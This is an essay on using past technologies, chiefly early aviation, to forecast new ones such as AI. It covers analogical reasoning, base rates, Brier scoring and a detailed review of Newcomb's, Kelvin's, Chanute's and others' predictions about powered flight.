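# Aviation, electricity and the internet as guides to technological change, and the record of forecasts that little will change

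## What a past technology can and cannot tell us about a new one

People often use historical analogies to predict what a new technology will do. They infer that it will follow a course like that of an older technology because the two are alike in some respect. Arguments about artificial intelligence often draw on the airplane, electricity or the internet, and the same example can support opposite conclusions. Someone might argue that nobody should put much weight on experts who doubt a new machine today, because experts wrongly denied that a powered machine would fly. But engineers also wrongly expected ever faster airliners, which could be a reason not to count on today's fast progress continuing.

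Both stories are true in outline, but they support opposite conclusions. A true story about a past technology is therefore not enough to make a good argument about a new one.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out an argument by analogy in three steps: an old case resembles a new case in certain known respects, the old case has some further feature, and therefore the new case has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it can range from strong to almost none.

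The argument from the experts is that experts called powered flight impossible and somebody built it anyway, so somebody will also build the new technology that experts call impossible. The argument from the airliners is that airliners improved quickly for a while and then stopped, so a new technology that is improving quickly will stop too.

Counting likenesses doesn't work as a way to judge such arguments, because a likeness can be real but irrelevant. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is the same length as", among line segments. (If A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, and so on.) Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of equal length to do so. According to the entry, nobody has found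 an acceptable general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, so each has to be judged on the facts of its own case. Three questions about those facts matter most.

One test of an analogy between two technologies is whether the feature they share caused the old outcome. The philosopher Mary Hesse made something like this a formal condition in 1966, requiring a causal link between the features that the two cases share and the feature that the argument carries over. The argument from the experts does badly on this test, at least as it stands, since expert denial did not make airplanes fly. The case supports a much weaker conclusion, that expert denial does not prove a machine impossible. The entry distinguishes analogies that make a claim probable to some degree from those that only make it worth taking seriously, and much confusion comes from offering the second kind as if it were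 the first.

Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He noted that metal points attract the fluid and predicted that they would also attract lightning. He was right, though he knew of no cause that connected this property to the other twelve. But Franklin also proposed an experiment to test his prediction, while someone who compares a new technology with the airplane may have to wait decades for a similar test.

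A past technology is a useful guide to a new one if the new one shares the feature that mattered in the past case. Suppose, for illustration, that airliners stopped getting faster because each further gain in speed cost more than passengers would pay. The airliner would then be a guide to a new technology whose gains also become more expensive, but a poor guide to one whose gains become cheaper. The comparison therefore depends on facts about the new technology, which is the case people know least about. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and take their light from it. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because so many relevant properties of the planets were unknown. Susan Stebbing, reading the same argument in 1933, found it "not unplausible" because Reid had claimed so little. Both reactions are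 reasonable, and arguments about new technologies divide readers in much the same way.

A critic can challenge an analogy with a past technology by looking for a third case, left out of the argument, that resembles the old one but ended differently. Walton (2012) lists this among the standard challenges in *Story Similarity in Arguments from Analogy*. One such case is the perpetual motion machine, which experts said nobody could build and nobody has built. Another may be the airship. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum essay about old technology predictions, says that airships flew in the middle of the nineteenth century and that many writers predicted how they would change the world. According to the commenter, nearly all of those writers were wrong because of details such as drag and the strength of the frame. The commenter cites no history for this, so the example illustrates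 the challenge better than it serves as evidence.

Walton also lists the more basic check of whether the conclusion holds in the old case. A famous anecdote may be false, or the expert in it may have denied a narrower claim than the anecdote suggests.

Some experimental evidence supports using analogies carefully. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions that people made in eight real conflicts. Experts working without a method were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. When experts described the analogies they knew of and an administrator derived forecasts from them, 46% of the forecasts were right. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience with the closest one. The experiment covered conflicts rather than technologies, and the experts in the last group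 may have known more to begin with, but the result fits the advice to look for more than one old case.

In a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran observes that analogies are much weaker than statistical arguments, and that people typically use them in fields they do not yet understand well enough for anything more definite. Almost by definition, a new technology is one of those fields.

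### Feasibility, diffusion and impact

A forecaster can also use a sound analogy to answer the wrong question. "Will this technology succeed?" combines three questions: whether anyone can make the technology work (feasibility), how fast it will spread (diffusion), and what it will change (impact). A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

The office computer is a familiar example. In 1975 *Business Week* published an article called "The Office of the Future". In it George Pake of Xerox predicted that by 1995 he would have a "TV-display terminal with keyboard" on his desk, on which he could call up documents and read his mail. As The Christian Science Monitor's *What ever happened to the paperless office?* notes, he was right about the terminal. That was a forecast about feasibility and, since he was describing ordinary office work, about diffusion. On impact he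 was cautious, and said that he did not know how much printed paper he would want. Vincent Giuliano of the consultancy Arthur D. Little was bolder. In the passages of the article that the blog Afflictor reprinted, he expected business use of paper for records and correspondence to be declining by 1980. (The article reported about as many experts on the other side.)

Paper use went up. The Alkaline Paper Advocate cites one trade magazine's estimate that American businesses went from 850 billion pages in 1981 to 1.4 trillion in 1984, a rise of about 65%. A single magazine's estimate is weak evidence, but American consumption of writing and printing paper, measured by weight, also more than tripled between 1959 and 1986. The historian Thomas Haigh, in a 2006 article quoted in *The Paperless Office of the Future, Still* (2011), says that people prepared documents on computers but usually circulated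 them on paper, and that they printed more than ever because printing had become so easy. Giuliano's forecast about paper could therefore have failed even if he was entirely right about the machines.

The gap can also appear earlier, when a technology works but few people adopt it. AT&T's Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, is an example. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* recounts that Bell Labs had a prototype by the late 1950s, and that public booths opened in New York, Chicago and Washington in 1964, at $16 to $27 for three minutes. In 1970 the company released a version for homes and offices. It needed three pairs of wires where an ordinary telephone needed one, with an amplifier every mile. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. The Picturephone failed commercially, although a researcher whom Carnegie Mellon University quotes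 on the history of video calls credits it with planting the seeds of what was possible.

*Futurism's Track Record* suggests that informed opinion badly underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists seem to judge feasibility better but tend to expect things too soon, and nobody seems to be good at foreseeing long-term social effects or which working inventions will sell. The essay presents these as impressions and says a systematic survey would be welcome. One commenter, relying on Paul Milo's book *Your Flying Car Awaits*, says instead that most predictions are wrong whoever makes them, and that too much optimism is more common than too little. Impressions from reading old predictions cannot settle which view is right, because of how people come across those predictions.

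### Two meanings of "things will stay the same"

The expectation that things will go on as they are is ambiguous. If a hypothetical machine's top speed was 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 in five successive years, one person with that expectation might mean that the speed will stay at 140, and another that it will keep rising by 10 a year.

| Forecast | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 140 | 140 |
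| Same trend | 150 | 190 |

The person who expects 140 is making a no-change forecast, which assumes the quantity will stay at its present level. The person who expects 190 is making a same-trend forecast, which assumes it will keep changing at its recent rate. The two forecasts are close after one year but 50 apart after five. If the true figure in year 10 is 165, each is wrong by 25, the first too low and the second too high. If the machine never gets any faster, the no-change forecast is exactly right and the same-trend forecast is badly wrong, even though the person who made it may have thought of it as the cautious view.

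Both are standard statistical methods. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of teaching notes, gives the no-change forecast as Ŷₜ = Yₜ₋₁, so the forecast for each period is the previous period's value. This suits a series that moves in random steps averaging zero, because past values then don't help predict the direction of the next step. If the average step is not zero, the forecaster adds it to the latest value once for each period ahead. For the invented machine, the average step is (140 − 100) / 4 = 10, so the forecast five periods ahead is 140 + 5 × 10 = 190.

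"Recent rate" also needs defining. Suppose the figures had been 100, 200, 400 and 800. A no-change forecast for the next year is 800. Repeating the last gain gives 1,200, and repeating the doubling gives 1,600. Either of the last two forecasts could fairly be called an extension of the trend. A claim that forecasts of continuity are usually right is therefore hard to assess until its author specifies the quantity, the period, and whether the level or the rate is supposed to persist.

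### Counting cases and scoring forecasts

A forecaster can learn little from a single past case about how often something happens. Estimating that requires a reference class (the set of past cases to compare with the new one) and a base rate (the share of those cases in which the event happened). If 20 of 100 comparable inventions reached most households within ten years, the base rate is 20%.

An estimate based on comparable cases depends on which cases are counted as comparable. Someone estimating the chance that a particular aircraft will crash could look at all aircraft, at aircraft of the same make, or at those the same company flew over the last ten years, and would get a different answer from each. The problem is worse for technologies. The airplane can be grouped with other vehicles, with other machines that experts called impossible, or with other inventions that armies wanted to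 buy.

Forecasters seem to benefit from using comparison classes, at least on some questions. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reviews the team that won a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Trained team members tagged their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. However, the questions mostly concerned political events less than a year away, and Kokotajlo notes that the finding is not direct evidence about forecasts of advanced technology.

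A base rate is unreliable if the cases behind it were collected because of how they turned out, an error called selection bias. As an invented example, suppose that on 1,000 occasions an expert said an invention would come to nothing, and that the expert was right on 950 of them. People forget those 950 inventions and the remarks about them, while the other 50 remarks go into books of foolish predictions. A reader of these books finds experts wrong in all 50 cases, when the true error rate is 5%. The real rate could be quite different from 5%, but it can't be learned from such books. Someone who collects only the promises that failed will likewise overestimate how often promises fail.

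Forecasters can be graded when they attach probabilities to their forecasts. They are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance do happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecast probability was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When it was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasts were informative, but the forecasters were far too confident when they predicted rain.

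The Brier score, which comes from the same article, puts accuracy into a single number. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, then gives it a 30% chance and the day stays dry, the score is

((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = (0.04 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.065.

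Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier counted the gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately and added them together, so his scores for yes-or-no questions run from 0 to 2 and are double these. Some later studies keep his scale.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good score. Kokotajlo gives the example of a forecaster who is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.16 on the 0-to-1 scale. Another who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores 0.065. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets the better, lower score because they know more.

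In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the forecaster scored 0.095 after halving. Someone with no skill who knew the base rate and answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Someone who was certain every time that it would stay dry would have been right seven times but scored 0.30, worse than answering 50% every time.

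## Before 1903: the experts who said powered flight would not come

Orville Wright made the first sustained and controlled flight in a powered airplane on 17 December 1903. In the years before, several eminent people had written that nobody would ever do this, or not for a very long time. They gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for their forecasts. But one of them, the astronomer and mathematician Simon Newcomb, explained his reasons at length, so readers can check each one.

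Newcomb was among the best-known scientists in the United States when McClure's Magazine published his article *Is the Airship Coming?* in September 1901. He began cautiously, saying he did not know whether physicists would one day learn to control gravity. He also declined to give a yes or no answer about what inventors could do with existing science, because critics would remind him of philosophers who had called things impossible that later happened. But by the end he claimed to have shown that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

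### Newcomb's argument from size

Newcomb asked his readers to imagine two flying machines of the same design, one twice as large as the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume and weight but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. He estimated that its engine would have between four and eight times the power of the smaller one. He concluded that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, built by a watchmaker and carrying nothing heavier than an insect. He saw the same law among animals, where the fliers range in size from insects to the condor, which was said to struggle to take off after a large meal.

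The geometry is right, but Newcomb compared the two machines as if they had to fly at the same speed. The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed through it, S the wing area, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. Lift grows with the square of speed. The larger machine needs eight times the lift from four times the area, so v² has to double, which means flying about 41% faster.

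Power is drag times speed. If the shape and angle stay the same, drag remains the same fraction of the weight, so the larger machine needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times the power. The table applies this to the Wrights' 1903 Flyer, with rounded figures for the real machine in the first column.

| | 1903 Flyer | Exact copy at twice the size |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with pilot | 750 lb | 6,000 lb |
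| Wing area | 510 sq ft | 2,040 sq ft |
| Weight per square foot of wing | 1.5 lb | 2.9 lb |
| Speed through the air | 30 mph | 42 mph |
| Power | 12 hp | 136 hp |

The Flyer's own figures fit the lift equation with C at about 0.64, an ordinary value for a curved wing.

Newcomb had a point about engines. A double-size copy of the Flyer would stay on the ground if its engine gave less than eight times the power, or under 96 horsepower. The copy would also be weaker, since its beams would have four times the cross-section but carry eight times the load. But a designer doesn't have to build an exact copy, and can brace the wings differently or fit an engine that gives more power for its weight. Engines had improved enormously. Octave Chanute, an engineer who built gliders and advised the Wrights, collected the figures in a paper printed in The Popular Science Monthly (1904). The steam engine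 that Henri Giffard put in an airship in 1852 weighed 154 pounds per horsepower with its fittings, while the one that Clément Ader put in a flying machine in 1897 weighed about 7. The Wrights' petrol engine weighed roughly 15, far from the best of its time.

Newcomb returned to the subject in October 1903 with an article in *The Independent*, a weekly magazine, which he reprinted in his book *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He explained clearly that speed matters, but he still left it out of his argument about size. His new illustration was a machine small enough for a watch-case that flies around a room carrying a button. If the machine weighs half as much as the button and can just lift them both, its wings lift the weight of 1.5 buttons. Doubled in size, it weighs as much as 4 buttons and lifts 6, so it carries 2. Doubled again, it weighs 32 and lifts 24, so it cannot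 fly. But if its engine can make it fly 41% faster after each doubling, it lifts 96 buttons at the largest size and carries 64 of them.

In the same article Newcomb conceded that his law applied only to machines of different sizes "on the same model throughout". Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could avoid the law by changing the design, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed, and joked that enough hummingbirds could carry a party of people through the air, but he doubted that anyone could combine their forces. After this concession, his law could still show that enlarging a toy was a bad way to build a man-carrying machine, but not that such a machine was impossible.

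As boys, the Wright brothers had run into the same difficulty. They later recalled building bigger and bigger copies of a toy helicopter and being astonished that the bigger ones flew worse.

Direct evidence against Newcomb also existed before he wrote. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim tested a steam-powered machine that weighed 8,000 pounds, more than ten times the weight of the Flyer. According to the figures in The Popular Science Monthly, the air supported its whole weight at 36 miles an hour. The machine then tore up about 100 feet of the upper track that Maxim had installed to keep it from rising too far. Maxim had enough lift and power using known metals and a steam engine. Chanute thought that Maxim and Ader had failed because their machines were unstable.

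### How Newcomb's claims turned out

The Wrights disproved the claim about a new metal or a new force within 28 months, using spruce, cotton cloth, steel wire and a petrol engine. The engine had an aluminium crankcase, but chemists had isolated aluminium in the 1820s. Newcomb had wanted a metal that, in a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick, would weigh no more than a ton and be as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.1 tonnes, close to his limit, but no known metal was nearly stiff enough. The Wrights didn't need such a stiff metal, because they joined two wings into a rigid frame with struts and diagonal wires, and their wings had only about an eighth of the area of Newcomb's sheet.

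He also expected that a flying machine, even with his new metal, would carry only its owner, but the Wrights carried a passenger in 1908. The prediction about the watchmaker was already out of date when he made it, because steam-driven models weighing more than 20 pounds had flown about three-quarters of a mile in 1896.

Newcomb's forecast about the trip from Boston to New York is harder to judge. He pictured a Bostonian taking his wings from the corner of his vestibule, and found it "hardly conceivable" that the man would arrive more quickly or cheaply than by rail. At the Flyer's speed, the 190 miles would have taken over six hours in still air, while a fast train took about five. Airliners later made the flight itself much shorter than the rail journey, so he was eventually wrong about speed, but he was right about cost for decades. When a young man named Atwood flew from St. Louis to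 New York by way of Chicago in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) pointed out that his machine had involved no new force or material. But even that article predicted a future for flying only where speed mattered more than cost.

Newcomb's forecast was most accurate for airships that float. He calculated that an airship carrying the same load as a railway train would need a thousand times the train's bulk and would meet a hundred times the resistance. He thought someone might build a steerable balloon, but that it would not carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions. The next month Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in Paris by flying one 3½ miles and back in half an hour. German airships later carried paying passengers, some across the Atlantic, but that business ended after the Hindenburg burned in 1937, and airships never became ordinary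 freight carriers.

He also made a good point about freight in general. He believed that delivering a pair of shoes from a New York shop to the buyer's home cost more than carrying them across the Atlantic, so a better way of crossing the ocean would save less than people imagined. Ships still carry most intercontinental freight by weight.

Newcomb's last forecast was that progress in the twentieth century would come "along lines that no one can anticipate". Antibiotics, nuclear reactors and the transistor all seem to fit the forecast, but he named no date or quantity, and it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong. He derived it from the rule that inventors almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors unless they find some agency that nobody had conceived of. The rule did badly on his own example of powered flight, and the petrol engine hardly counts as such an agency,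 since people were already driving petrol cars in 1901.

Newcomb regarded the main point of his article as a warning against answering every objection with "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible". He called this inference unsound when the wonder is one that people have long sought and never found. For example, mathematicians had solved far more complicated problems than squaring the circle, but when they finally investigated whether it could be done, they proved that it was impossible. He also cited an expedition to Texas that Congress had paid for to bring down rain with explosives, though the same people would have laughed at a plan to raise the tide in New York Harbor with dynamite.

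He was right that the telegraph was no evidence that anyone could build a flying machine, and the Wrights' success does not change that. But squaring the circle was no evidence against one either, because mathematicians had proved that impossible, while birds showed every day that something heavier than air can fly. In 1903 Newcomb replied that a bird does not have to carry a man, whose 150 pounds might be "an insurmountable obstacle". By then gliders had carried the German engineer Otto Lilienthal on more than 2,000 flights.

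### After Langley's failed launch

Newcomb's second article and the most famous newspaper forecast about flight both followed a public failure by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Langley had built the successful steam models of 1896, and the US War Department then paid him to build a machine large enough to carry a man. John Lienhard writes in the University of Houston's *Ahead of its Time* that everyone expected Langley to win the race to fly.

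The Scientific American article *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, of 17 October 1903, describes the trials of Langley's machine. A broken valve and other defects spoiled the first, and a propeller flew off in the second. On 7 October the machine slid along 70 feet of track at 40 feet a second, hovered for a moment and plunged into the Potomac with Langley's assistant Charles Manly aboard. Langley, who was in Washington that day, concluded from Manly's report that a clutch on the launching track had not released in time, and he denied that the engine lacked power. He tried again on 8 December, and the machine again fell into the river.

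Chanute also blamed the launching gear, and wrote in The Popular Science Monthly that the failures did not prove the machine worthless. But he judged from newspaper photographs that Langley had enlarged his models, and that this must have made the machine very frail. If Chanute was right, Newcomb's law was a fair warning to Langley, because it applies to enlarging a model.

The New York Times printed its editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* two days after the October crash. Its anonymous author supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Because birds speed up this process by trying to fly, while a machine is only passive matter, the author thought mathematicians and mechanics might need "from one million to ten million years" to build a flying machine. These estimates are a thousand times those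 for birds, and the editorial gives no reason for the multiplier.

Much of the piece is mockery. It suggests that Manly wore a cork jacket to keep warm in the upper atmosphere, and describes the machine going into the river with a "plunk". Its one real argument is that builders never reproduce a design exactly, and that a flying machine may tolerate much less error than other machines do. Scoring the million years as a forecast would be silly, but the closing advice, that people could use their effort more profitably, was probably sincere. The newspaper repeated it without the jokes on 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, when it urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money.

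Newcomb's article in The Independent appeared on 22 October. In the passage now quoted most, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, he asked how an aeroplane could ever land. Only its speed held it up, he argued, so it would begin to fall as soon as it slowed down. The pilot could tilt the wings more steeply, but that would add resistance and slow the machine further. In *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* he also wrote that a stopped engine would be fatal, whereas a steamship with a broken engine still floats. He thought it fair to deduce that nobody could overcome the difficulty, partly because Maxim had not followed up his experiment.

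Newcomb's argument that an aeroplane could not land safely was weaker than his argument about size, because gliders, which are aeroplanes with no engine running, had already landed safely thousands of times. Pilots land roughly as he described, by raising the nose close to the ground so that the added resistance slows the machine just before it touches down. He also imagined a speed of "several hundred feet per second", but the Flyer flew at about 44. On its first flight, into a strong wind, it passed over the ground at only about 10.

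Parts of the October article proved much more accurate. Newcomb thought that if any flying machine could work, the most promising design was two sets of sails whirling in opposite directions, an arrangement some later helicopters used. He had more hope for an airship at least 200 feet in diameter and four or five times as long, which might travel far faster than an ocean liner. The Hindenburg was narrower, but it was about 800 feet long and several times as fast as the liners of 1903. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary from the time, confirms that the original article included this preference for airships.

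In his most confident sentence, Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could let men "fly long distances through the air", and that this had been demonstrated as completely as any physical fact. The sentence appears in his 1906 book, but he notes in the preface that the chapter came mainly from The Independent and partly from McClure's, so the book alone does not establish when he wrote it. The claim was false by October 1905, when Wilbur Wright flew 24 miles. Newcomb may not have believed the reports. Few people had seen the Wrights fly, and in February 1906 the Paris edition of the New York Herald was still asking whether they were "fliers or liars".

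### Kelvin's letter and Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Writers often quote the British physicist Lord Kelvin as saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists this as a misquotation with no known authentic source. *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of mistaken predictions, printed the sentence without a reference, according to the quotation site *Lord Kelvin citáty*, which is not a strong authority.

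Kelvin did write on 8 December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who had invited him to join the Aeronautical Society. Kelvin declined, saying that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard of. He gave no argument and did not call anything impossible. In a newspaper interview in April 1902 he went further, saying that no balloon, aeroplane or glider would be a practical success. The famous sentence attributed to him may be an invention, but it is fairly close to his general view.

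The other favourite example comes from Wilbur Wright. In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, he confessed that in 1901, two years before he and his brother Orville flew, he had told Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. People cite this to show that even an inventor can fail to foresee his own invention.

Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, doubts that Wilbur's remark shows so much. The only evidence for it is Wilbur's own account, seven years later. Wilbur may have made up the remark to improve the story, misremembered it, or said it in a moment of frustration without meaning it as a forecast. Even if he did mean it, he said it once and in private. A commenter on the post objects that Aird is only speculating and offers no evidence against Wilbur's account.

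Wilbur's other statements support the view that he was frustrated. He wrote to Chanute in May 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man". *The Wright Brothers*, a chapter in a history of aeronautics, quotes an address he gave to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, weeks after the brothers had returned from a disappointing season of gliding. He told them that people already knew how to build wings, and engines light enough to drive them. Only balance and steering remained, and once someone had worked those out, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He may still have privately expected the last step to take fifty years, but these statements suggest that he did not think the problem was hopeless.

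Newcomb's first article appeared in the same month as this address. Newcomb thought inventors still lacked the materials and engines for flight, but Wilbur, after two seasons of experiments on a windy beach, thought they already had both and lacked only a way to control the aircraft.

### The people who expected flight

Many of the people who had built craft and tested them in the air expected human flight to come. Lilienthal wrote in 1889 that continued research would bring the first human flight ever nearer, even if it lasted only a few seconds. Chanute predicted in 1894 that inventors would first develop a soaring machine for one person, and then a motor-driven one for several passengers. He had studied past failures and concluded that stability would be the main obstacle once engines were light enough. Langley wrote in 1897, based on his work with models, that the air would soon be open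 to travel.

Baden-Powell developed a train of kites that lifted him as high as 300 feet in a basket chair, and he rebuilt the Aeronautical Society after its membership had fallen to three, according to the University of Houston's *Baden Baden-Powell*. Pritchard (1956), in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell*, writes that Baden-Powell, a regular soldier, saw the chief value of conquering the air as military. He asked what Londoners would say when they saw a hostile craft carrying dynamite over St Paul's Cathedral. He called the craft an "aerostat", which normally means a balloon, so this forecast doesn't show that he expected aeroplanes to do the bombing.

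The novelist H. G. Wells, who had built no aircraft himself, wrote in *Anticipations* (1901) that anyone who knew the work of Langley, Lilienthal, Maxim and Chanute would expect a successful aeroplane long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950", and that armies would use it at once. Wells was an optimist, yet his date was almost the same as the one in Wilbur's gloomy remark to Orville, and neither man expected success as early as 1903.

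Specialists were growing more confident about powered flight just before the Wrights succeeded. In an article described by Ptak (2020), a writer named Nimführ called the Wrights' glider a very significant advance in March 1903 and said it now needed an engine. When Chanute visited Paris that April, he was surprised to find the French turning away from balloons. Even Charles Renard, a pioneer of the steerable balloon, had reportedly come to favor flying machines. Chanute visited the Wrights' camp in November and judged their attempt the most promising yet.

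Most of the sceptics had been less involved in the work. Newcomb was an astronomer, and Kelvin gave no sign of having studied the trials he dismissed. Joseph Le Conte, who argued in 1888 that nothing over about fifty pounds could fly because no heavier animal does, was a professor of natural history. George Melville, who in 1901 saw no basis for commercial or military hopes, was the US Navy's chief engineer and understood engines, but he had not built flying machines. Thomas Edison was an exception, having experimented a little with flight himself, and in 1895 he declared the possibilities of the aeroplane exhausted.

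Judging from a handful of surviving statements, the sceptics do not seem typical of people who had worked on the problem. Working on a problem does not by itself make someone's forecast trustworthy, because people who think a problem hopeless rarely spend years on it. The people working on it will therefore tend to be hopeful whether or not they are right. Inventors had been hopeful about flight for centuries, but the experimenters of the 1890s had better grounds for hope. They could point to models that flew, gliders that carried people, and a machine that had lifted four tons.

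Even Chanute, who understood what the Wrights had done better than almost anyone, drew the limits of flight too narrowly. He read a paper to the American Association for the Advancement of Science thirteen days after the first flight, and The Popular Science Monthly printed it. In it he predicted that flying machines would become fast and be used in war, in sport and to carry messages, but he wrote that they were "not to be thought of as commercial carriers". He argued that they would stay small and carry few passengers because, for the same design, weight increases as the cube of the dimensions and wing area only as the square. Higher speeds would reduce the wing area needed to carry a man, he added, but not by enough to allow much greater loads. Chanute had been right that people would fly, but he used Newcomb's argument to forecast what flying would change.

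## After the first flights: fast progress, then a plateau

Wilbur Wright flew before crowds in France in August 1908, and Orville did the same near Washington in September. After that, few informed people doubted that airplanes could fly, and people argued instead about what they would be used for. Chanute's forecast that they would never be commercial carriers was typical of the next few years. Such forecasts concern diffusion and impact, not feasibility, and some stayed accurate for decades.

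### Doubts about what airplanes were for

In 1908 the Manchester Guardian wrote that it could see no practical use for a flying machine heavier than air. Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias* traced the remark to an article comparing the Wrights' machine with airships. An airship needed no runway, could hover, was easy to control and carried many people at about 650 feet, while the Wrights had reached only 20 feet. The newspaper thought that anyone with a gun could hit an airplane flying so low, and that its pilot would be too busy to observe the ground. But on 14 August of that year it also asked who could say that the flying machine had less potential than the steam engine, in a passage reprinted by the website Aviation Quotations.

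Fatal accidents added to doubts about the airplane. The French pilot Léon Delagrange died in a crash at Bordeaux in January 1910, and on 15 January the Literary Digest asked whether the airplane belonged with the tightrope and the loop-the-loop. The technology site Gizmodo pairs this with a more careful argument from The Engineering Magazine of December 1909. That author saw no reason the Wrights could not fly thousands of feet high or hundreds of miles, but did not believe the airplane would "ever be a commercial vehicle at all". The author thought it might do some scouting and carry messages in war, but that enemy airplanes would get in the way and bad weather would ground it most of the time.

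William Pickering, an astronomer at Harvard, made the most quantitative case against large, fast aircraft in the magazine Aeronautics in June 1908. He began with the story of a famous scientist who had declared that no steamship could carry enough coal to cross the Atlantic. Pickering thought the story was apocryphal but a useful warning. He then dismissed as "wholly visionary" the idea of giant flying machines carrying crowds of passengers across the Atlantic. Even if a machine could cross with one or two passengers, he wrote, only someone rich enough to own a yacht could afford it. He also saw no hope of matching the speed of racing cars with the devices of the day, because air resistance grows as the square of speed and the power needed as the cube.

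The 1903 Flyer made about 30 mph on 12 horsepower, so by Pickering's rule about speed it would need about 900 horsepower to reach 127 mph. A French Deperdussin racer reached that speed in 1913 with 160 horsepower, because its designers had given it a much more streamlined shape and smaller wings. Like Newcomb's law about size, Pickering's rule holds only for a fixed design.

Pickering's forecast about the Atlantic was much more accurate. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in 1919, but they carried no passengers. Pan American didn't begin regular passenger service by airplane until 1939, and a return ticket cost $675, about the price of a new car. Pickering's forecast about war proved wrong much sooner. According to Aviation Quotations, he called the idea that flying machines could drop dynamite on an enemy a popular fallacy. But in 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on a camp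 in Libya.

Waldemar Kaempfert, the managing editor of Scientific American, wrote in June 1913 that an airplane would probably never carry more than five or seven passengers. Igor Sikorsky flew 16 people in a single airplane in Russia in February 1914.

### The remark attributed to Foch

Ferdinand Foch, who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, is supposed to have called airplanes interesting toys of no military value. Aviation Quotations dates the remark to 1911 but cites only a French book from 2012. In another version, he says that for the army the airplane is zero.

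The historian Martin Motte examines that version in his introduction to Foch's *De la guerre* (2023). The British writer Basil Liddell Hart printed it in a 1931 biography without citing a source. Marc Bloch repeated it in 1940 from a single source, which placed Foch at an air race in Nancy in August 1910 as commander of the 20th Corps. Foch did not take over that corps until 1913. Press reports of the race don't mention him, and Motte found that he was in Russia at the time, as a guest at army manoeuvres.

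This rules out Nancy, but Foch may still have made the remark elsewhere. In another account, he made it to a representative of the newspaper Le Matin a few weeks later, at the French manoeuvres in Picardy. Nobody seems to have produced a record from 1910 or 1911, so the remark is weak evidence of what Foch thought, and weaker evidence of what the French army thought. General Pierre Roques, who ran French military aviation, said after the same manoeuvres that airplanes were as indispensable to armies as cannons and rifles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hydroretro's *Le Grand Concours d’Aviation Militaire de Reims 1911* describes a more mixed result, in which the airplanes of 1910 were unsuited to some military tasks but might already have helped the artillery by observing.

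### Judging a technology by its first version

Pessimists Archive uses the term "beta bias" for when people compare an early version of a new technology with a developed version of an old one and overlook how much the new one may improve. The Manchester Guardian's comparison of altitudes is a clear example, since pilots were flying above 10,000 feet by the end of 1910.

The diagnosis doesn't fit every doubter. The Engineering Magazine expected great improvement and still saw no commercial use. A reader commenting on the Pessimists Archive article objects that the airship was hardly mature in 1908. By the commenter's count, accidents had destroyed 12 of the first 19 Zeppelins by 1913, yet airships remained the better way to carry passengers over long distances until the end of the 1930s. On that account, the Manchester Guardian's view of long passenger routes held for nearly thirty years,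 although its view of war was proved wrong within six. American airlines also depended on government mail payments until the mid-1930s.

The error is harder to correct than to spot. Someone in 1908 who allowed for future improvement in airplanes would have had to allow for it in airships too, and this would not have shown which of the two would improve more.

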